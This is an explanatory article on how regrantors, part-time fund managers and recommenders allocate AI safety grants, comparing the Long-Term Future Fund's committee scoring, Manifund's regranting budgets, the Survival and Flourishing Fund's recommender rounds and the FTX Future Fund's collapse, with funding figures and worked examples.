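# Regrantors, part-time fund managers and recommenders in AI safety grantmaking

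## What these roles are and how they differ from a program officer's job

Regrantors, part-time fund managers and recommenders direct charitable money to AI safety projects, but grantmaking is not their main job. AI safety is the research, policy and training work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in these roles do such work themselves, by running research organisations, writing about the field or studying AI models, and spend some of their time deciding which other projects get money. The field's largest funder relies instead on program officers, salaried employees whose main job is to investigate and recommend grants.

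Each of these people has some grant authority, meaning the power to decide, formally or in practice, that a grant goes ahead. A fund manager shares this authority with the rest of a committee that decides a pooled fund's grants. A regrantor holds it alone, over an individual budget of someone else's money, subject to review by the charity that hosts the program. A recommender has less authority. Recommenders evaluate applications for a funding round, an algorithm turns all their evaluations into suggested amounts, and the funder can still change the result.

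A researcher with no employer might want six months' salary to study the inner workings of AI models. Joseph Bloom was in roughly this position in July 2023. He had already done six months of independent research, and a $25,000 grant paid for six more, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post by the charity that handled the money. That is a little over $4,000 a month, a very small sum by foundation standards. A request like his could go to a committee, to a regrantor or into a recommender round.

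### A committee fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years a well-known place to send such a request. Individuals could apply at any time, without an introduction or the backing of a charity.

A committee decided which grants the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made. Linchuan Zhang, one of its members, introduced some of the team at the start of a public question session in September 2023. Asya Bergal, the chair, was also a program associate at Open Philanthropy, the foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Oliver Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. Zhang was a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research institute, and Caleb Parikh led EA Funds, the grantmaking program to which the LTFF belonged. This mix was deliberate. *Closing the LTFF*, the August 2026 announcement by one of the people who ran the fund, explains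 that it had largely relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it wanted to fund and a minority of their time on grants.

Donors gave to the fund and left the choice of grants to its managers. Not all of the managers were paid, at least at first. Zhang wrote that he "started volunteering" there in early 2022, though by September 2023 he was temporarily working on the fund almost full-time. The positions were open-ended and weren't tied to a funding round or personal budget.

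Such a committee could handle many small requests. In the same session, Habryka said the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of roughly 1.5 full-time staff, and Parikh gave a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. The managers closed the LTFF in August 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin.

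### A regrantor

Bloom's money came from regrantors. Manifund credits Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch with his grant and with a separate $2,500 grant to Neuronpedia, a project whose tools Bloom later worked on. Chen is also Manifund's founder, so in this case one of the people choosing the grants was also part of the host organization, which is not usually so.

In regranting, a donor splits a sum among several people, and each decides which projects to fund within the donor's aims. A researcher needs to convince only one of them and can get an answer within days. Manifund took the model from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX backed and that ran a regranting program in 2022.

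A regrantor may fund a researcher who has not asked for money. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, had research ready to start and was unsure whether to approach the AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker gave $7,200, which paid for five weeks of Long's time so that he could do research instead of applying for jobs. This opportunity was part of Becker's dealflow, the grantmakers' term for the funding opportunities that reach a particular person, especially those that other funders do not see. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists three qualities for the role, which are dealflow, taste and hustle.

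Regrantors' budgets are modest. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and for 2026 Manifund proposed starting budgets of $100,000 each for ten to fifteen people if it could raise another $2 million. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to fifteen people with a track record and $50,000 each to twenty more. Regrantors keep the role until their money runs out, and Manifund adds to the budgets of those whose grants it likes. It asks donors to add 5% for its operating costs, but its proposal includes no fee for the regrantors.

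Most of the money regrantors give away belongs to other people, but some of it is their own. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* invites people with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 to act as regrantors of their own funds. Manifund is thinking particularly of employees of AI companies, since some of them now have wealth to give away. These regrantors are donors who use Manifund's systems, and nobody has delegated anything to them.

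### A recommender round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) cannot recommend money to an individual who has no fiscal sponsor, which is a registered charity that receives and pays out money for a project with no charitable status of its own. Our researcher therefore has to reach an agreement with such a charity before applying. SFF does not help applicants find other funders.

With a sponsor in place, the researcher fills in one form, which also serves as the application for a Speculation Grant. These are fast grants that people called Speculators approve between and during the main rounds. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of funders, counts around 40 Speculators with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, and the grant also guarantees the application a place in the next full round.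 SFF reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, but this figure covers only applications that got into a round, so an applicant can't use it to estimate the odds of approval.

The recommenders then must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. For those they evaluate, they estimate how much good each additional dollar would do. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the job as deciding how worthwhile a donation to each charity would be, given Jaan Tallinn's charitable goals. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has supplied the fund's money since it began in 2019. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him as a second funder in the main round of 2026.

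No single recommender can approve a grant alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $202,000 for research led by James Payor, payable to a charity called the Good Forever Foundation. The six recommenders on the main track contributed $105,000 of that recommendation, the three on a freedom track contributed $34,000, and the three on a fairness track contributed nothing. The remaining $63,000 came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an average of everyone's inputs. Speculators had already approved $210,000 for Payor, slightly more than the final recommendation.

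Without that early money, our researcher could wait about as long for a recommendation as the requested salary would last, because a full round takes six to eight months from announcement to recommendations.

A recommender serves for one round. SFF brings in new people each year, though some return, such as Mowshowitz, who served in 2021, 2024 and 2025. SFF's guidance for the 2026 round sets out what recommenders must read and when their final numbers are due, but does not state a fee.

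Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a similar process and calls the same role an evaluator. Evaluators receive a published rate of 2% of the money funders direct through them, so a $25,000 grant would yield $500 for the evaluators behind it. Habryka expects the work to take at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and another 20 to 30 each round, and he intends the role to continue across rounds. An individual can apply without a sponsor because the platform provides fiscal sponsorship if the work qualifies as charitable.

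### The salaried alternative

Most of the field's program officers work at Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Manifund counts 217 staff at Coefficient, of whom 119 work on grants and 43 are on AI-focused teams. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, although it also runs some open calls.

A program officer is a salaried employee of one funder, and the job continues after a grant round closes or a budget runs out. Fund managers and regrantors usually work elsewhere and get most of their income there. A program officer also has colleagues who handle operations, whereas a regrantor relies on the host charity for payments and paperwork.

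The roles sometimes overlap. Bergal was a fund manager at the LTFF while she was a salaried grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Manifund describes its regrantors to donors as "part-time program officers". Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund full-time and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

Small requests don't always stay with the salaried staff either. Until September 2026, our researcher might have applied to Coefficient's own program for career development and transition funding. Coefficient has since handed that program to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time AI safety or biosecurity work. BlueDot takes 12 days on average to decide.

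Before approving a grant, any of these grantmakers has reason to ask what would happen without it (the counterfactual), including whether another funder would pay. If nobody else would have funded the researcher, an LTFF grant may be the reason the research exists, but if Coefficient would have, the grant mostly saves Coefficient some money. Bergal estimated in 2023 that about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. This small overlap makes duplication less likely, but it doesn't show what the other 90% would have done after a refusal, and some might have done similar work in a job.

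Grantmakers in this field also tend to accept that many of their grants will achieve little. In hits-based giving, a funder supports a range of risky projects and expects a few large successes to produce most of the benefit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) and Manifund both use the term for their own processes. A hits-based funder may prefer to give $25,000 to a researcher with a one-in-twenty chance of an important result than to one who is nearly certain to produce a competent but minor paper.

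### How much money each one moves

The sums differ enormously. The figures below come from Manifund's bulletin as it stood on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 |
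| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M (successor fund) | 1 (successor fund) |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 |

The average grant (the first column divided by the second) is about $1.8 million at Coefficient, $400,000 at SFF, $60,000 at the LTFF and $40,000 at Manifund. Manifund's average is per funded project, not per payment. A request for $25,000 is close to the usual size at the LTFF and Manifund but far below it at Coefficient.

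Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses from public information and that some money appears in more than one row of its full table, for instance when another fund makes its grants through Manifund. It does not think this changes the overall picture. Manifund intends to count only AI safety money and staff, but SFF's $35 million covers every cause. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI share at about $29 million of the $34.33 million recommended that round. Coefficient's total comes from its public grant lists, which leave out some large AI grants. Manifund's $6 million includes all donations on its platform, and the thirteen regrantors account for about a third of it.

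The staff column needs even more care. Coefficient's 75 is an estimate that adds a share of the operations and communications staff to the 43 people on AI teams. SFF's ten are employees of its sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, so they do not include the twelve recommenders or the Speculators. Manifund's two also exclude the regrantors. Dividing dollars by staff to compare efficiency therefore leaves out most of the people who made the decisions.

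The LTFF gave unusually little in 2025. By Zhang's account, it gave about $10 million across some 250 grants in 2022, more than eight times the 2025 amount in the table.

### Chronology

- 2017: The LTFF starts as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving.
- 2019: SFF begins, with Tallinn's money.
- 2022: The FTX Future Fund runs the regranting program that Manifund later copies.
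- 2023: Manifund launches its own program, with about $2 million to allocate over six months.
- 2023: Lightspeed Grants, a forerunner of Lightcone Commons, opens for applications.
- July 2026: Habryka announces Lightcone Commons.
- August 2026: The LTFF's managers close the fund, and EA Funds launches the Transformative AI Fund.

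## How a committee of part-time managers decides on a grant

Suppose our researcher had sent the $25,000 request to the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2023. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a post for donors that Zhang and Parikh wrote for the fund that month, explains the scoring. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), written as she was stepping down as chair, covers who did the work and how that had changed.

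### From application to investigation

At a question session that the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held in December 2020, a team member estimated that applying took one to four hours for someone who already had a well-developed project. Some applications had nothing to do with the fund's purpose, such as requests to support a local recycling charity. The fund accepted about 15–30% of the applications that weren't obvious rejections.

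The chair gave each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who assessed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost. Applicants moving into AI safety from another field, such as physics, did not need a record in AI safety. Bergal said in 2020 that she considered how impressive their work was by the standards of their own field and what their references said. She also talked to applicants and gave a lot of weight to whether the proposal showed an understanding of the topic.

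References sometimes counted for more than the investigator's own opinion of the research. In 2019 Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to measure and limit an AI system's effects on its environment. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report that he thought this line of work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. But he admired how Turner had taught himself the field, and researchers he trusted were excited about the results. He wrote that he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one that large, without their endorsement.

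Habryka checked grants less thoroughly when little could go wrong. In that round, he felt least confident about a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning and AI safety, and he had not had time to look into the reviews he had received of Lummis's work. He was comfortable with this because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much damage.

### The vote

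After investigating, the manager scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.9 in August 2023. In principle, a zero meant the grant was no better than burning the money. A negative score meant the project would do more harm than good, even ignoring its cost.

Say the investigator gives our researcher's project +4 and a second manager gives it +3. A third manager suspects that the work would help companies build more powerful AI faster than it would help anyone make AI safe. These scores are invented, but the fund used all three thresholds at different times.

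| Third manager's view | Score | Average | Passes at 2.0 | Passes at 2.5 | Passes at 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that it is harmful | −2 | 1.67 | No | No | No |
| Confident that it is worthless | 0 | 2.33 | Yes | No | No |
| Suspects slight harm but is unsure | +1 | 2.67 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withdraws the score | none | 3.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are based on habits that managers described in the comments on the August 2023 post. One usually gave a mildly worrying project a score well below the threshold but still positive, so that colleagues who felt more confident could outvote them. Another gave a negative score but, when unsure, offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly.

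In a group of two or three voters, a firm negative score was therefore close to a veto. Even if everyone else gives the maximum, the average can't reach 2.9 when one of two voters gives a zero (2.5) or one of three gives a −2 (2.67).

Averaging made it easier to fund a project that one manager loved and the rest found merely decent. If one manager in five gives +5 and the other four give +2, the average is 2.6, so the project passes a threshold of 2.5 even though four of the five scored it below that. A member of the team defended the rule in 2020 by saying that it let an excited minority make a grant that most of the committee would not have approved.

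The threshold depended heavily on available money. It was 2.5 in December 2020, later fell to 2.0, and returned to 2.5 from November 2022 until July 2023. The fund then raised it to 2.9, when donations were unusually low and applications unusually strong. The same project, with an average score of 2.67, could have passed in June 2023 and failed in August. Zhang and Parikh estimated that $5 million over six months would bring the threshold back to 2.5. They gave invented but representative examples of grants the extra money might fund, including $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to spend nine months on safety evaluations with a senior researcher.

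These averages measured merit only roughly, because managers were mainly judging whether an application would clear the threshold and took less care over the exact score when the answer was obvious. A project that scored 4 was not necessarily twice as valuable per dollar as one that scored 2. Managers were still drawing a similar line in late 2024, when they published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which describes disguised versions of applications that the Long-Term Future Fund had narrowly accepted or rejected.

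### Payment

Grants that passed the vote were formally only recommendations. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) announced its April 2019 round, the Centre for Effective Altruism still had to check that each grant fitted its charitable purposes and that it could practically make the payment, and it could refuse. By 2023 Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, did these checks and paid the grantees. One manager recalled in Zhang's question session that Effective Ventures preferred not to handle grants below roughly $2,000 because the paperwork could outweigh the benefit.

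In 2020 the fund required all grantees to report how they had spent their money, and it evaluated in detail the past work of anyone who wanted a renewal. Grantees whose plans changed, for instance because they found a job, could return money.

### From group discussion to a second reader

In April 2019 the committee decided on a whole round of applications together. Its members voted independently and also tried to reach consensus through discussion, and the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the public explanation. By December 2020 five volunteers were deciding by average score, without needing to agree. Bergal said then that the fund supported lots of projects that at least one manager thought were below the bar for funding.

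The Long-Term Future Fund (2021) reported in May that its regular team was Bergal, Habryka and Adam Gleave. It had also begun experimenting with temporary guest managers to help evaluate applications. The arrangement lasted, and in September 2023 Zhang hoped that a new group of guest managers would relieve the shortage of time.

New managers also added to the chair's work. Bergal found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its investigator had been with the fund. When she didn't know how much to trust an investigator's summary, she felt she had to read the full application herself.

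By 2023 the fund received far more applications, partly because people could now apply at any time. Most went to a single manager, and a second reader, often Bergal, checked the result. When Bergal joined, the chair differed little from the other fund managers except in assigning applications. As chair, she also tracked deadlines and, as she put it, was "half-heartedly managing a small team" whose members did not interact much by default. She said the culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

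The managers gave slightly different accounts of how many people judged a grant. Habryka said in September 2023 that in the vast majority of cases, one manager evaluated the grant and the chair then sanity-checked it, while Zhang said that about two or three people usually rated each one. These accounts are consistent if Zhang was counting the chair. Daniel Eth, who also voted on grants, said that more people scored an application when it was close to the threshold or when a wrong decision would matter more.

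This makes the case in the table above unusual for 2023. If the investigator liked our researcher's project and the chair saw nothing wrong with it, the third manager might never have read the application, let alone objected. When someone asked Habryka which grants divided the managers most, he could only guess, because they had few occasions to find out that they disagreed. He suggested projects that risked bad publicity and projects meant to improve how people reason.

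### Harmful grants and blind spots

A committee is supposed to stop grants that would do damage. In the 2020 session Bergal gave examples of how a well-meant project could do harm. It could speed up a dangerous technology more than the safety work, or approach policymakers carelessly and leave them less willing to engage with the field later. A large outreach program for high-school students that went badly could turn parents against the next one, even if better people ran it. Bergal did not think most projects were harmful. According to an estimate in another answer from that session, extra caution about serious harm affected fewer than 10% of decisions, though the share was higher in community building, biosecurity and policy.

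Funders who act separately can't easily stop such projects. If nine out of ten funders correctly judge a project harmful, it still goes ahead if the tenth disagrees and funds it. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and the fund's managers gave it as a reason for their caution. Averaging scores guards against it within a committee, but a rejected applicant can still go to another funder.

Several managers may also know things that a single manager doesn't. Jonas Vollmer, who headed EA Funds in 2020, argued that a committee has a wider range of contacts and opinions than a single decision-maker and makes more robust decisions. He also thought that coordination becomes disproportionately harder as a committee grows, and suggested that the fund might expand by creating several committees.

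Parikh put more weight on experience. A commenter on Bergal's post had asked why the fund struggled to recruit when the FTX Future Fund and Manifund seemed to find part-time grantmakers easily. The commenter reasoned that expertise should matter less if marginal grants differ little in value. Parikh replied that quite a few grants that look marginal to some people look "pretty negative" to others, particularly experienced managers. Bergal had seen weaker evaluators miss a consideration that made a grant bad and turn down projects she thought were really good.

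If they are right, a careless approval can do harm beyond wasting the money. But neither gave an example, and an experienced manager who is too suspicious would report the same thing. The fund's staff had a reason to avoid examples, since publicly calling a project harmful could hurt the person behind it.

### What review by committee costs

The case for letting regrantors decide without a vote, as Manifund does, is that each extra committee member adds time and may dislike an unusual idea that the first reader rightly liked. A regrantor who rated our researcher's project at +4 could have funded it in every row of the table.

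Some people at the fund shared the worry about unusual ideas. One manager said in 2020 that pressure towards lower-risk grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value, and particularly regretted Alex Zhu's departure. In April 2019 Zhu had recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them, a reason that is hard for a colleague to verify. Vollmer thought some of the April 2019 grants were poor, but he did not say which.

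It isn't clear that voting caused the caution. The person who raised the subject in 2020 suspected that managers were choosing grants they could easily justify to donors, and a regrantor spending a donor's money may feel the same pressure. According to another answer, the fund was close to neutral about risk and heard about twice as many complaints that it took too much risk as that it took too little. The questioner suggested borrowing a rule from Open Philanthropy that gave each grantmaker more discretion over up to 10% of their grants. Such a rule would protect some unusual grants while keeping the committee.

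Shared decisions can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Bergal wrote that the part-time managers were not formally managed or held accountable, which made it hard to count on them to work regular hours or meet deadlines. A former manager replied that managers had a fair amount of power but little time, training or guidance. They relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so people they already knew of were much more likely to get money. They also found it harder to make large grants to ambitious new organisations.

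The former manager blamed this mostly on lack of time and wanted the fund to hire people who had more hours and less expertise. A second reader who was equally busy and knew the same people would not have helped much.

The commenter who had asked about recruitment proposed a compromise. A junior grantmaker would evaluate each application and rate its potential for harm. A senior colleague would check only the grants above some level of risk, and the junior would decide the rest. This would save much of the senior managers' time, but it relies on juniors to recognise danger, which Parikh and Bergal doubted they could do. To address this, the commenter suggested training juniors especially in spotting downsides.

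The fund could test some of this with its own scores. In 2020 one member of the team wanted to review grants that managers had sharply disagreed on, to see whether the fund should seek more consensus or pay for anything that at least one manager was excited about. The comparison could not include projects that a sceptic had blocked. A member of the team knew of no rejected application that had turned out really well, but had not looked systematically and would have heard only about those that someone else funded.

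## How regranting works: personal budgets and decisions by one person

A regrantor who likes our researcher's $25,000 request can fund it without asking a colleague for a score.

### From a donation to a grant

Donors to Manifund's regranting program give money to the charity that runs the website. They can support the whole program and let Manifund divide their gift, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new regrantor. The regrantor's budget appears as a balance on the site and can go only to projects. Manifund's *Austin Chen* page, for instance, describes the founder's regranting budget as "not withdrawable".

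Our researcher could post a proposal on Manifund for any regrantor to read, or a regrantor could contact the researcher first. The regrantor offers an amount and publicly explains why, Manifund's staff check that Manifund can legally make the grant, and the researcher withdraws the money. When Manifund launched the program in 2023, it expected most grants to start with a conversation and take less than two weeks after that. By 2025, Manifund said it could get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

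Regrantors can pay in stages. Joel Becker gave AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, $72,000 in four payments between July and December 2025. Regrantors can also change their minds about what to fund. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had planned to fund individuals researching it. He then gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, mainly because he valued its conference venue.

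Because regrantors already have the money, they can also promise it to someone who has not yet decided to start a project. Manifund considers this one of the main advantages regrantors have over funders that wait for applications.

### The Future Fund's trial

In February 2022 the Future Fund invited 21 people to try regranting. They received budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, that would expire after about six months. The fund reasoned that large funders miss good opportunities, and it wanted people with their own contacts to find them. The fund was less willing to approve grants to organisations that other funders in the same community already supported. Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas, deal with the grantees and check the quality of their own work.

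In early April the fund expanded the program to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000, and set aside over $100 million for the trial. It also signed up more than 50 "grant recommenders", who could suggest grants through a simpler form but had no budgets. People were assigned to the two groups partly at random. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) explained in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that staff would "presumptively approve" a regrantor's choice after screening it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. This usually took less than 72 hours. One regrantor had read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. Staff approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down an offer from a law firm.

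By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, of which about $11 million went to AI.

| Size | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | $2M |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | $7M |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | $23M |

The mean grant was about $185,000, but most were much smaller. Many of the small grants supported students and people changing careers. Eleven large grants made up about three-quarters of the money, including $5 million for Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models.

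Manifund's 2023 launch post says that the Future Fund distributed about $100 million through regranting, but this looks like the amount the fund had set aside. The June update supports a figure of only $31 million, though regrantors may have given away more by the autumn.

The team liked the results. Most of the grants went to opportunities that staff wouldn't otherwise have known about, and each dollar took less than half as much staff time as a dollar granted through the fund's open call. Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion any special weight. If so, regrantors contributed mostly by finding projects, and only around $6 million depended on trusting their judgement over the staff's. But these were early opinions from the people who had designed the program, who planned a more systematic review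 after October.

More than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers because Chen suspected that the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad. He decided to launch without pay and return to the question later.

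### When the donor collapsed

Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Regrantors therefore could not spend what remained of their budgets or keep promises they had already made.

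Some grantees had relied on money that never came. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* mentions a PhD student who told Reuters that he had to drop out of his program at Cambridge.

Grantees who had received their money didn't know if they could keep it, because US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate reclaim some earlier payments. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, on the blog Aceso Under Glass, is a first-person account by a grantee who received $33,000 through the regranting program in summer 2022 to find or train research analysts. She had about 20% left when the fraud came out. Her regrantor had already told her she could spend it on anything reasonable, but she decided that it belonged to FTX's victims. She emailed the estate for months without a reply and eventually planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger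 charity. She also knew a grantee who had quit a job and moved countries expecting the funding to continue.

The FTX estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to a court examiner's findings quoted in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. Its lawyers concluded that recovering the smallest donations would cost more than the donations were worth, but many people with grants below $50,000 had received letters asking for the money back. The US deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, though a grantee in New Zealand noted in the comments that other countries may allow more time.

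Manifund's donors give their money to a charity before anyone can regrant it, so a donor's later financial failure wouldn't by itself empty the budgets. The program could still run out of new money. A single anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the roughly $2 million available for Manifund's first round in 2023.

### What Manifund's regrantors have funded

According to Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors made 331 grants to 201 projects from 2023 to July 2026, worth $5.1 million in total. Funding averaged about $15,400 per grant and $25,400 per project.

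Regrantors made 146 of these grants in the 2025 cycle, spending $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. The mean grant was about $13,600, and half were $6,000 or less. Manifund had told regrantors' donors to expect grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Fifty-four grants were below that range, often for travel or a short project. Six were above it and made up about a third of the money.

Adding up the listed grants gives these totals for each person. They are approximate because the dashboard rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars.

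| Regrantor | Grants | Total | Share of money | Among the ten announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $450,000 | 23% | Yes |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $351,000 | 18% | Yes |
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $215,000 | 11% | No |
| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 | 8% | Yes |
| Richard Ngo | 3 | $120,000 | 6% | Yes |
| Ethan Perez | 2 | $110,000 | 6% | No |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | 5% | No |
| Thomas Larsen | 5 | $100,000 | 5% | Yes |
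| Lauren Mangla | 4 | $100,000 | 5% | Yes |
| Marcus Abramovitch | 7 | $95,000 | 5% | No |
| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 | 5% | No |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 10 | $83,000 | 4% | Yes |
| Nuño Sempere and Isaak Freeman | 3 | $200 | 0% | No |

Most regrantors gave away close to $100,000, Manifund's minimum budget. Nanda and Becker gave far more, together directing two-fifths of the money. Kidd and Chen made almost half of the grants but gave only 15% of the money, because they tended to contribute a few thousand dollars at a time.

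Manifund announced ten regrantors for 2025 and later said that thirteen had given away $2 million. The list of grants shows fourteen givers, or twelve without the two who gave $100 each. Seven of the fourteen were not in the announcement, and three announced regrantors (Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu) have no grants on the list. Adding Kidd, Abramovitch and Chen, who had all been regrantors in 2023, to the ten announced names would make thirteen, but that total can't cover everyone behind the $2 million because it leaves out Perez and Bates, who gave $210,000 between them.

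Manifund's "2025" regranting cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Regrantors gave about $2 million during the cycle, including about $840,000 in 2026. The remaining $1.1 million is roughly a fifth of all donations through Manifund in calendar 2025. Counting the full $2 million as 2025 donations would overstate that share as a third.

It is unclear whether a 2026 cohort exists. Manifund was still raising money for one when it published its 2026 appeal, which mentions a grant that Coefficient announced that July. Manifund's bulletin, updated on 1 November 2026, invites donations to regrantors but doesn't name a new cohort or say how much has been raised for one. The public record therefore shows the ten to fifteen regrantors only as a proposal, and the grants from early 2026 in the table belong to the previous cycle.

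### How one grant draws others

In February 2026 Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle a transition to superintelligent AI. He had asked the group to apply. Perez added $100,000, Bates $50,000, Mangla $10,000 and Kidd $5,000. Nanda seems to have given first, since the dashboard lists grants from newest to oldest and his is the last of the five. Forethought's $365,000 was the largest total for any project in the cycle, and all of it came from regrantors.

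Approval from five regrantors is stronger evidence that a proposal is good if each of them evaluated it independently. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a regrantor approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. One approval then raises the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to 70%, and five independent approvals raise it to almost 99%. If the first regrantor evaluates the proposal and the other four copy the decision, the project's page still lists five names, but the chance that the proposal is good is only 70%.

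The Forethought donors' published reasons suggest some independent judgement. Perez wrote that the group's work had been among the biggest influences on his safety research and had raised areas he hadn't considered, which he could know without looking at Nanda's grant. Bates praised the group's strategy work and added that it seemed somewhat short of money. The dashboard shows no reasons for the two smallest grants. Copying would be understandable for grants of that size, because a busy regrantor with $5,000 to add has little reason to repeat an investigation that a colleague has already done before granting $200,000.

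Readers also can't tell how many regrantors looked at Forethought and decided against it. They see five approvals and no refusals because a regrantor who dislikes a proposal usually does nothing, whereas a committee member can give it a low score that counts against it.

In other cases, regrantors sometimes formed their views independently and sometimes deferred to each other. In 2023 several regrantors were interested in Apollo Research before they had discussed it, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, and three of them then coordinated a $310,000 grant. Manifund says that Rachel Weinberg and Kidd added money for Timaeus, another research group, because Evan Hubinger had funded and endorsed it. Deferring to Hubinger may have been sensible if he knew the subject better than they did.

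Larger funders can also add money to a project after a regrantor has funded it. Nanda gave Leech $8,000 towards a review of AI safety research in 2024, Chen mentioned it in a forum post, and Coefficient then paid for the rest. This lets a regrantor with a small budget bring in more money, but it also leads other funders to repeat the regrantor's mistakes.

Shared grants are common, even though the program is built around individual decisions. In the 2025 cycle, 25 projects had more than one regrantor, and they received nearly two-thirds of the money. The main exception among the large projects was Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney that received $150,000 from Becker alone, though he wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion of the group.

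### Variations on the personal budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's roughly 40 Speculators work much like regrantors. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began. Their grants also lead into a funding round, where other people review each project and can decline to give it more money, but by then the project has usually received the first payment. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable, but he had already received a Speculation Grant.

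Lightcone Commons gives some invited people, its "direct grantors", a budget for immediate grants. If the next round allocates money to the same project, the first of that money reimburses the budget. A direct grantor who backs a project the evaluators don't want would presumably not get the money back, and so has a reason to predict the evaluators' opinion. This may discourage the unusual grants that a personal budget is supposed to make possible.

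Some regrantors spend their own money. Leo Gao, for example, asked Manifund to help with the logistics of a microgrants program and launched it the day he sent over his plan. He wanted to fund unusual and ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support. By the time Manifund described the program, he had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety work. Manifund treated it as a pilot for asking regrantors at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets. A regrantor who does this has no donor to satisfy for that money, but also has less reason to listen to criticism.

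Abramovitch leads the Falcon Fund, which Manifund launched in April 2026. It looks more like a small conventional fund, with an open call, grants mainly between $25,000 and $150,000, and a decision in about a week. When he renewed the call in September with $500,000 available, the fund had made five grants totaling $140,000.

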